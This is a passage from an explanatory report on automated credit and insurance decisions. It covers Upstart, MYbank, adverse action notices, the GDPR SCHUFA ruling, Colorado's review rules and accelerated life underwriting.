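Earlier figures use slightly different definitions. NAFCU, a trade group for credit unions, reported 87% for mid-2023, under a definition that covered the process through final funding and made no exception for car and home loans. In a letter to the FDIC, Upstart (2024) said that more than 80% of borrowers got instant approval with no documents to upload. The automated share fell slightly in 2026 because Upstart is making more secured loans, which are less automated, according to StatementDog's *Upstart Holdings, Inc.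 (UPST) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of the company's earnings call.

OppFi arranges small, expensive loans for people with poor credit. PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations* quotes its chief executive, Todd Schwartz, as giving an auto-approval rate of 79% for the fourth quarter of 2025. OppFi's earnings releases define this rate as the share of approved loans that no processor or underwriter decided. The article takes it to mean that software approved nearly four in five applications, but the rate does not count the applications OppFi refused.

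OppFi's figure can't be compared with Upstart's 91%, because OppFi counts approvals, while Upstart counts loans that people took and requires the later checks to be automatic as well. Suppose a lender approves 100 people, 79 of them by software. Sixty take the loan, including 50 whom the software approved, and staff check documents for 10 of those 50. The lender is 79% automated by OppFi's definition, but 67% (40 out of 60) by Upstart's.

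A high rate also does not mean that the loans are good. In the same quarter, OppFi's losses on bad loans were 45% of its revenue, up from 42% a year earlier. The company attributed part of the increase to inflation squeezing its customers' budgets.

### What people at Upstart and its partners decide

Lenders on Upstart's platform choose what kinds of loans they want. KBRA, a credit rating agency, says they use the company's application process, model and checks to lend according to their own underwriting standards. A credit union might exclude applicants below some credit score, or accept a lower return to offer its members better rates. Under US supervisory guidance, a bank remains responsible for work it gives to an outside firm, so its staff must make sure the model is sound before they rely on it.

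Investors have a similar influence. In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61% of the loans made through Upstart by value, banks and credit unions kept or bought 31%, and Upstart held 8%. If investors want a higher return, borrowers' rates rise, as they did in 2022 when funding became scarce.

Upstart's staff handle the cases that the automated checks cannot clear. The company spent $52.6 million on verifying and servicing loans in the second quarter of 2026, 34% more than a year earlier, while the number of new loans rose by 50%. That spending includes collecting payments on older loans, so it doesn't measure the cost of manual checks alone. Upstart's payments to lenders and investors for faulty loans rose from a negligible amount to $22.6 million. Identity theft is one of several grounds for these payments, but Upstart does not report in its filing how much of the increase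 came from fraud that the software missed. The company says fraud rates have stayed very low.

The partner banks may soon have less influence. *Inside Upstart's journey to get a bank charter approval* (Lucy, 2026) reported that on July 23, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, conditionally approved Upstart's plan to open its own bank. Upstart still needed approval from the FDIC for deposit insurance and from the Federal Reserve to become a bank holding company, according to *Upstart wins conditional approval for national bank* (Bacudo, 2026). *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) reported that the new bank would become the "primary originator" and displace the banks that are now the legal lenders. Other firms would still buy the loans and could refuse certain kinds, but for most new loans Upstart would both build the model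 and approve its use. Federal bank examiners would supervise that work directly.

### MYbank's "3-1-0" loans

MYbank, an online bank in China, lends to small businesses without staff on a much larger scale. It opened in 2015, and its largest shareholder is Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay and is affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba. The bank calls its method "3-1-0", meaning three minutes to apply, one second to approve and zero staff.

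The bank's borrowers are mostly shopkeepers, online sellers and farmers who have no audited accounts and little property to pledge. The bank can see an Alibaba seller's sales, refunds and customer ratings, or the payments that a noodle stall's customers make by scanning an Alipay code. It also uses satellite images to estimate what a farmer is growing and how the crop is doing. Since 2022, borrowers who want a higher limit have been able to upload photographs of contracts or invoices for software to read.

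Bloomberg reported that MYbank had lent 2 trillion yuan to nearly 16 million small companies in four years (*Jack Ma's $290 Billion Loan Machine Is Changing Chinese Business*, 2019). The average borrower then owed about 30,000 yuan (a little over $4,000). According to Bloomberg, each loan cost MYbank about 3 yuan to process, compared with about 2,000 yuan at a traditional bank. On a 30,000-yuan loan, 2,000 yuan is nearly 7%, which is more than many short loans earn in interest. MYbank would not have made most of these loans if an employee had to review each one. MYbank said it had served more than 53 million small businesses by the end of 2023.

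Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, compared two ways of predicting default, using 1.8 million loans from a leading Chinese online bank. One applied machine learning to the platform's data, and the other applied a conventional scorecard to the financial data that banks normally use. The first predicted defaults better, both in normal times and during large outside shocks. Both the additional data and the more flexible model contributed to the improvement. The platform's data could also substitute for a missing credit history, and the gains were larger for smaller firms and firms in smaller cities. One of the researchers worked for Ant Group, which had an interest in the result.

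Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about stress in *How Do Machine Learning and Non-traditional Data Affect Credit Scoring?*, a study of a different Chinese lender. After regulators tightened the rules on shadow banking in late 2017 and credit became scarcer, machine learning with non-traditional data predicted losses better than conventional models did. Its advantage was smaller for borrowers with longer credit histories, for whom conventional models already have a good deal of data.

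Both studies compare one model with another and do not show that losses stay low in a bad year. A model can rank borrowers correctly while all of them become riskier. MYbank's annual reports show bad loans rising from about 1.3% of lending at the end of 2019 to about 2.3% at the end of 2023.

A cut-off score lets researchers measure how credit affects borrowers. In *FinTech Credit and Entrepreneurial Growth*, Hau, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared sellers on Alibaba just above the score needed for an automatic credit line with sellers just below it. The two groups were nearly identical apart from their access to credit. Sellers with access had faster sales growth, and their ratings from customers improved. The effect was stronger for sellers with little collateral.

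In *Data versus Collateral* (2020), Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues studied more than 2 million Chinese firms that borrowed from both Ant Group and ordinary banks. Bank credit rose and fell with local house prices, while Ant's credit followed the firm's own transactions. A shop whose sales drop for two months because its street is closed for repairs may therefore lose its credit just when it needs cash, with no loan officer to consider the cause.

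A Kenyan bank and the phone company Safaricom launched M-Shwari in 2012. It offers 30-day loans through the mobile payment service M-Pesa, and software sets each customer's first limit from their use of M-Pesa and phone credit. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021) compared people just above and just below the cut-off for qualifying. About a third of those who qualified took a loan. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to cut spending after a setback such as an illness.

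### Giving reasons for a refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to explain why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, give the lender 30 days from a completed application to send its decision. In an adverse action notice, the lender must state the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough, and neither is a reference to internal policy. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. (European applicants have rights to an explanation under data protection law instead.)

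When a lender uses a scorecard, one method in the commentary for finding the reasons for a denial is to subtract the applicant's points on each factor from the average for people who only just passed. For example, an applicant might get −13 points for one late payment and −4 for a low income, while people who only just passed averaged 4 for payments and 1 for income. The shortfalls are 17 and 5, so the notice lists the late payment first.

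Subtraction doesn't work when the effect of one fact in a model depends on others, so many lenders use Shapley values instead, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose the model gives a typical approved applicant a 4% chance of default and the refused applicant 16%. The refused applicant differs in two ways, a high card balance and a new job. Changing only the card balance in the typical file raises the risk to 8%, and changing only the job raises it to 6%.

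| Order in which the facts change | Due to the card balance | Due to the new job |
|---|---|---|
| Card balance, then job | 4 points | 8 points |
| Job, then card balance | 10 points | 2 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 points | 5 points |

The two averages add up to the 12-point difference, and the notice would list the card balance first. But the job might come first if the applicant were compared with all applicants instead of approved ones. A model with 2,500 variables also spreads the effect of heavy card use over dozens of related inputs, so someone has to decide which inputs to group and what to call the group. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, and Stanford researchers tested tools for explaining such models. Some reliably identified inputs that drove a refusal, but none was best for every purpose.

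The CFPB wrote in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complex to explain. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest phrase from its sample form. If a lender cuts a customer's credit because of where the customer shops, for example, "purchasing history" may be too general. Even an accurate reason may not help the applicant much. Someone in a new job who is given the reason "length of employment" learns what counted against them, but not whether six more months would be enough.

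### Discriminatory effects

US law bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics. For decades, regulators also applied a test of effects called disparate impact. A practice that ignores race can fail this test if it harms one group much more than others and the lender has no good business reason for it. Even a practice with a good business reason can be illegal if another method would serve the same purpose with less harm. The test matters more for software than for loan officers, because a model with no race variable rarely leaves evidence of intent.

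Upstart's use of education shows how hard the legal test is to apply. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted test applications that differed only in the college attended. It found that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, was offered a more expensive loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method but agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for alternative models with a smaller gap. By the final report in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer result. Even a small loss of accuracy costs somebody money, and the law does not specify how large a loss is acceptable.

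The federal government has since moved away from the disparate-impact test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement the lowest priority they could, and that July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed rewriting Regulation B to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover discriminatory effects. The ban on unequal treatment and the duty to give reasons are written into the act. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts has done.

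### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. No court ruled on the state's allegations.

One allegation concerned Earnest's use of the cohort default rate in a refinancing model. This rate is the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans within a few years. Two nurses with the same salary and clean payment record could get different results because their former classmates had repaid differently. According to the attorney general, this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms because they were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates.

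The state also alleged that Earnest's software used a "knockout rule" to automatically turn down applicants who were not citizens or permanent residents, and said this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. A knockout rule is a written policy rule that refuses an applicant before the model has any effect, and it needs no machine learning.

The state also alleged that Earnest's underwriters could depart from the model without adequate oversight, and that Earnest had trained a model on its employees' earlier discretionary decisions. A model trained on past approvals learns which applicants the staff favoured, including any prejudice in their choices, rather than which applicants repaid. According to the state, Earnest had also failed to test its models for discriminatory effects and had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.

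Besides paying the $2.5 million, Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and the immigration rule in the ways the state had challenged. It also agreed to keep an inventory of its models, test them for unfair effects, assign named staff to oversee them and report regularly to the attorney general. The state required people to examine the model, the written rules and the pattern of staff overrides, but it did not require an employee to review each application.

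## Credit scores that settle the decision: the SCHUFA ruling and the right to human review

An American lender may let software refuse an applicant without human involvement, as long as the lender gives its reasons and does not discriminate. A lender in the European Union also needs a legal ground for making the decision this way. That requirement comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

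### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats the article as a ban, so a firm can break it even if no customer objects.

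A firm may still leave such a decision to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards for the person.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An online lender will probably rely on the contract exception. Lawyers disagree about how strictly to read "necessary", since an employee could always have read the application instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would let an automated decision count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

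A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let the customer ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. These rights apply after the software has decided, so a bank can automate the first decision on every application and still comply, as long as an employee reconsiders a refusal when the applicant asks. The limits are tighter for health data, which a life insurer's software may use in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

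These protections apply only to solely automated decisions, which are harder to identify when two firms are involved. If a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank refuses the loan, the bureau can say that it decided nothing, and the bank can point to the employee who signed the letter.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, made the first of those arguments when it said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. It was replying to a woman known in the court papers as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her, and she had asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret.

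In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

To decide whether Article 22 applied, the judges had to interpret "decision", which the GDPR doesn't define. They read it broadly enough to include calculating a person's chance of repaying. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The judges also concluded that the score significantly affects the applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"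 on it.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made that decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, since a bank generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates it. Two firms could therefore divide the work and leave the applicant with nobody who had to explain the result.

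Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit score legally counts as a decision if the bank almost always acts on it, regardless of who formally approves or rejects the loan.

Under the ruling, a bureau whose scores have this effect can still produce them if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court saw only one German law that might authorise SCHUFA's scoring. That law regulates the use of a score, not its creation, and the court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

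The ruling also left open how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a certain score, while another weighs the score against salary and account history and refuses 55. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, but the second may not. If it doesn't, the same score from the same bureau would be a decision at the first bank and an input at the second. A bureau therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores to tell which rules apply to it.

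### What explanation a refused customer is owed

If a decision is solely automated, Article 15 of the GDPR lets the person affected demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU decided what that phrase covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low.

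The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain. The bureau went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling CK more than it already had, and lost in October 2019. It had told her only that its method gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, then decided that this information was enough.

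CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court found that the information the bureau had sent her, including a score, showed her credit standing as very good, while the assessment behind the refusal showed the opposite. An expert appointed by the court thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the result.

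The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to see which of their data it used and how, even if the system is complex. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

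For example, a lender could tell an applicant who scored 583 against a cut-off of 600 that the score would have been 604 without last spring's late payment. An American notice might list only "late payments". The European explanation also shows whether that payment made the difference, but not whether the lender was right to give it so much weight.

A firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. The authority or court may decide that the customer should see all of the information, part of it or none, but it has to consider each case individually. An Austrian law excluded access, as a general rule, where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found that law incompatible with the GDPR. The process protects trade secrets but can be slow for the customer.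 The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK first won in court.

### A fine in Hamburg

In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When the customers asked why, the company did not explain the reasons adequately. The website datenschutz notizen describes its answers as boilerplate.

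The HmbBfDI fined the company for the poor explanation, not for using software or for turning down people who could have paid. It reduced the fine substantially because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the company accepted the fine.

In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority had fined a bank €300,000 for much the same failure, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, a report on the city's website. The bank had refused to give a customer comprehensible reasons for the automated rejection of a credit card application.

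### What counts as meaningful human involvement

A firm can avoid Article 22 by having a person take part in the decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained how much that person must do. They need the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

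The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber employees had taken part in the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

Two American states have written similar tests, which both apply from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes California's, which determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply at all, as the European test does. Colorado's, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, describes the review that a person can request after a refusal.

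| | EU guidelines | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override it |
| Evidence | All relevant data | The output and other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence |
| Knowledge | Competent to change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has training and knows the system's uses, limits and main factors |
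| Time per case | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |

At a hypothetical bank, a clerk handles 240 credit decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and confirms them all. The screen shows a name, a score and the word "approve" or "decline". The bank's policy forbids lending to anyone who scores below 600.

The clerk's review fails every test in the table. The EU guidelines would treat the refusals as solely automated, because the clerk cannot change them and sees only the score. California's rules lead to the same result. In Colorado, if a refused applicant asked for a review and the bank sent the file back to this clerk, that would not be what the statute calls meaningful human review.

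Suppose the bank now lets the clerk override the score but doesn't change the screen or the workload. The clerk has formal authority but still has no payslip or account history to compare with the score, so the bank fails again, this time for lack of evidence. None of the tests sets a minimum review time, but time still matters because two minutes is too short to read a file.

The bank then gives the clerk the whole file and 20 minutes for each case. The clerk handles 24 cases a day and agrees with the score in 23 of them. This could well be meaningful involvement, since a clerk who reads carefully will usually agree with a good score. But a clerk who has stopped reading will usually agree too. The bank could check whether the clerk is reading by adding test files with known errors, such as a monthly income entered as €2,000 when the payslip shows €4,000, and counting how many the clerk catches.

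Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit bureau's score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be drawing strongly on it even if its staff review each file carefully. Article 22 would then cover the bureau's score, though not the lender's own decision.

### New EU rules on credit and insurance

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws had to apply from November 20, 2026, covers most consumer loans but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of a borrower "involves" automated processing, the borrower can ask for human intervention, which includes an explanation and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The processing doesn't have to be solely automated, so a lender can't avoid this obligation by having an employee confirm the score.

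The AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. The list also includes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not car insurance, home insurance or loans to companies. Some simple scorecards may not be covered either, because it is unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the act, as Poretschkin found.

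Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override a result, and stop the system. The bank or insurer using the system must assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

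None of this requires a person to approve each loan, so a lender might meet much of the oversight duty by having someone monitor the system and intervene when needed. An applicant who wants a person to review their case has to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date for these uses to December 2, 2027. Monitaur, which sells software for managing AI, calls the delay a "16-month runway" for insurers. Most of the rules will apply to systems already on the market by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterward. A bank could therefore use an old credit model for years without having to meet most of the rules, but lenders that rebuild their models regularly won't be able to do so for long.

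### The United Kingdom after the 2025 act

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser provisions that came into force on February 5, 2026. For most solely automated decisions, a firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can rely on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

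The old restrictions largely remain for health data and other sensitive information, so the change helps an online lender more than a life insurer.

The act also puts the test of meaningful human involvement into statute. A firm applying the test must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The clerk's confirmation of 240 scores would fail the test in Britain too. But the consequences would be milder, because the bank would have to give its customers the safeguards without having to justify automating the decision.

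British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU. So it is still an open question whether a British credit bureau's score can itself be a decision.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date.

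The act covers software that "materially influences" decisions in lending, insurance and several other areas, even if a person makes the final decision. A firm must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. A lender can combine this explanation with the notice of reasons that federal law already requires. The consumer can then correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review.

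Several provisions weaken that right. A firm has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Insurers covered by Colorado's earlier law on algorithms and external consumer data automatically count as complying. Most of the act doesn't apply to health insurers, because other state laws address their medical denials. Consumers cannot sue under the act. The attorney general enforces it, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

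The attorney general also has to write detailed rules by January 1. According to the law-firm blog Byte Back (2026), the first draft, published in August, required a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker where feasible and protected from pressure by managers. It also banned the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology for the review, so a bank could not answer an appeal by running the file through a second model. A revised draft followed on October 6.

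### The case against stricter review

Business groups objected to both drafts. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear and complained that the state had published no estimate of what compliance would cost (letter by Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that banking and technology groups also feared conflicts with existing laws. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), urged the state to strengthen the rules.

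Cost is a strong argument against having employees check every refusal in advance, but a weak one against reviewing refusals when applicants ask. The lender in the earlier example refuses 800 of 1,000 applicants. If an employee spent 15 minutes on each refusal, the work would take 200 hours, which could easily cost more than a lender earns on small loans. Reviewing only the 16 refusals that applicants appeal would take four hours. Better notices would probably lead to more appeals, but even if a tenth of the refused applicants appealed, the reviews would take 20 hours.

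Reviewing applications after a refusal also doesn't delay anyone the software has approved, and an applicant who was refused instantly may be glad to wait a week for a second look.

SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, raised a more practical problem. Its members use software to pick out the accounts, applications or transactions that staff should examine. It argues that this sorting should not count as influencing the decision, that human review at such an early stage is difficult "if not impossible", and that firms should be able to deny requests for review in some situations. Sorting would indeed be pointless if a person had to review every case first, but it also determines which cases a person sees. Customers whom the software refuses without referring them to staff have the most reason to ask for a review.

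Lenders can also argue that software is consistent. Two underwriters may treat identical applicants differently, and one underwriter may be stricter at the end of a long day. But consistent software also repeats its mistakes. If it misreads self-employed income, it does so for every self-employed applicant, and an appeal may be the first sign of the error. Experiments and field studies can test how often reviewers correct such errors and how often they add new ones.

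The Chamber's best objection is to how the October draft treats reviewers who agree with the software. The draft presumes that the software influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw objects that this treats a correlation as a cause. An underwriter who reads the whole file and independently reaches the right answer still triggers the presumption whenever the software is also right. Firms can rebut it with evidence that the reviewer examined substantial other information. Keeping that evidence is a real burden, but without some such presumption a bank could call the clerk with 240 cases an independent reviewer and leave the customer to prove otherwise.

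The letter also asks Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because the tools have no discretion. That makes sense for a rule that applicants must be 18, but the exemption would be much broader if it also covered credit score cut-offs. A bank that refuses everyone who scores below 600 leaves its staff no discretion either, and the CJEU treated SCHUFA's score as a decision because banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low.

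## Acceptance and pricing in life, car and home insurance

A life insurer that is unsure about an applicant can order a medical examination. In traditional underwriting, the applicant gives blood and urine samples, and an underwriter reads the results and assigns a risk class, which determines the premium. The process can take a few months and puts some customers off.

Accelerated underwriting skips the medical examination for applicants who look healthy on other records. In *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024), Seeman and Herzog date the first American programmes to 2012 and most of the others to 2017 and 2018. Seeman and Herzog work for the US arm of Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers).

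### Life insurance without a medical examination

The software first checks whether the product, the amount of cover and the applicant's age qualify for the faster route. It then collects records such as prescriptions, driving offences, credit data and the answers the applicant gave to other life insurers. Rules and statistical models compare these records with the application. An insulin prescription, for example, could trigger a rule that refers the file to an underwriter.

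The applicant then gets an instant offer, goes to an underwriter who can still decide without an examination, or has the examination after all. Insurers fall back on the examination when the records don't contain enough information about the applicant's health, according to *Accelerated Underwriting*, a guide from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their work. Insurers therefore often look more closely at applicants whom the software can't approve, whereas lenders often immediately refuse borrowers who fall below a cut-off.

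Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus* explains that "accelerated" refers to whether the applicant gives samples, and "automated" to whether software or a person decides. For its *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), the reinsurer Gen Re surveyed 30 US life insurers about their 2024 applications. About 12% of applications qualified for a fully automated decision, 47% qualified for a faster route that was not fully automated, and 41% went through traditional underwriting. The survey left out policies decided automatically from only a few health questions, so the automated share of all US life insurance is higher than 12%.

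British insurers automate much more. UnderwriteMe, which runs a platform where financial advisers apply to several insurers at once, reported that 85% of applications for life cover in 2024 went through without staff review, as did 80% of those for combined life and critical illness cover (FF News' *Nine in Ten (90%) Life Cover Applications With Mental Health Disclosures Instantly*). The rate for income protection, which pays people who are too ill to work, averaged 62% over 2023 and 2024. Swiss Re puts the global average for life insurance closer to 75% and says that even advanced systems refer many American cases to staff (Insurance Business' *Swiss Re launches AI-powered Underwriting Ease to streamline life insurance reviews*). Both companies sell underwriting software, so they have a reason to publish high figures.

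Applicants with complicated health can be worse off when fast decisions become the norm. Some firms told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers' dealings with customers, that straight-through processing can make insurers compete less for vulnerable customers whose applications are harder to process. These firms also worried that insurers would stop innovating if all of them had to ask the same questions. An adviser quoted by FF News said that a referral can take many months and that some clients lose interest in the meantime. But UnderwriteMe says its platform instantly accepted 90% of life applications that mentioned a mental health condition. Many of those applicants would once have waited for an underwriter.

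### How life insurers check the software

A lender often learns within a year or two whether it misjudged its borrowers, but decades may pass before enough of a life insurer's customers have died to show whether it misjudged them, so the insurer needs another way to find mistakes.

One way is the random hold-out. The insurer picks some applicants at random from the accelerated route and gives them the full examination anyway, then compares the two risk classes. The other is an audit after issue, in which an underwriter obtains the customer's medical records once the policy has started. Seeman and Herzog combined both kinds of check from 30 programmes, covering more than 33,000 people who applied between 2013 and 2023. The check produced the same risk class as the accelerated decision in 81% of cases. A follow-up, Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated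 underwriting*, separates the two methods:

| | Random hold-outs | Audits after issue |
|---|---|---|
| Main new evidence | Examination and laboratory tests | Doctors' records |
| Same risk class | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated extra cost of deaths | 12% | 15% |

The last row shows what insurers call mortality slippage. If an insurer would expect $100 million in death claims after full underwriting, 12% slippage means it should expect $112 million for the same customers in the classes the faster process gave them. Audits find fewer errors than hold-outs, but their estimates of the cost are higher because medical records more often reveal serious conditions for which the insurer would have refused cover. Hold-outs find more small errors, including cases where the faster process was too harsh. They also miss some people with something to hide, because on average 10% of applicants withdraw when an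 insurer selects them for a hold-out.

These figures are estimated from changes in customers' risk classes, because few of the customers have died yet. Two-thirds of the insurers in Gen Re's survey estimated their own slippage at between 6% and 15%, which is at least consistent with Munich Re's figures.

The common causes of error are weight, tobacco use, cholesterol and blood pressure, all of which a medical examination measures. In the Munich Re data, 40% of confirmed tobacco users had not disclosed their tobacco use on their application. An underwriter who read the same file without a laboratory test would probably have believed them too. Dropping the blood test therefore seems to account for most of the lost accuracy, and replacing the underwriter for much less.

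Insurers know about this cost and accept it. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) compares it to the cost of a sales promotion. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old man wants $250,000 of cover for 20 years. The faster process puts him in the best class for non-smokers, while full underwriting would have put him in the standard class. The mistake costs the insurer $69 in expected claims at today's value. If the examination would have cost more than that, the insurer saves money by skipping it. The same mistake for an older man with a larger policy could cost far more.

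About four in five of the insurers that answered Gen Re's question on pricing build slippage into their premiums, so customers who tell the truth about smoking help to pay for those who don't.

Electronic health records may recover much of the lost accuracy. When Munich Re had underwriters reassess more than 800 files with these records added, the share of applicants who could get an accelerated decision rose from 68% to 79%. The underwriters also refused 4% of cases that would otherwise have received an offer, and referred another 8%. Munich Re sells services in this area, and it tested the records on old files rather than in a live trial. But if insurers adopt these records widely, their software will be able to refuse more people instead of sending them for an examination.

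### How a car insurer calculates a price

A car insurer usually starts with a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each fact about the driver, the car and the area. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Fact about the driver | Factor | Yearly price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | $800 |
| Lives in an area with many claims | 1.25 | $1,000 |
| Caused one accident | 1.40 | $1,400 |
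| Has a good insurance score | 0.90 | $1,260 |
| Drives few miles | 0.95 | $1,197 |

Because the factors multiply, the same accident raises some drivers' prices more than others'. It adds $342 to this driver's price, but would add $219 in a quiet area with a factor of 0.80.

Insurers commonly estimate the factors with a generalized linear model, a close relative of the logistic regression behind many credit scorecards. The model predicts the logarithm of the expected claims cost as a sum of contributions:

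ln(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + …

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product, so a contribution of 0.336 for an accident becomes a factor of e^0.336, or about 1.40. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that some car and home insurers now use machine learning to set these factors.

The insurance score in the table comes from the customer's credit file. It works like a credit score but predicts insurance claims instead of default. It can take into account the age of the oldest account, recent applications for credit and the share of card limits in use, so a person who has always paid on time can still score badly. If a poor score carried a factor of 1.60, a driver with a poor score and no accidents would pay $1,520. That is $323 more than the driver in the table who caused an accident, with the same area and mileage.

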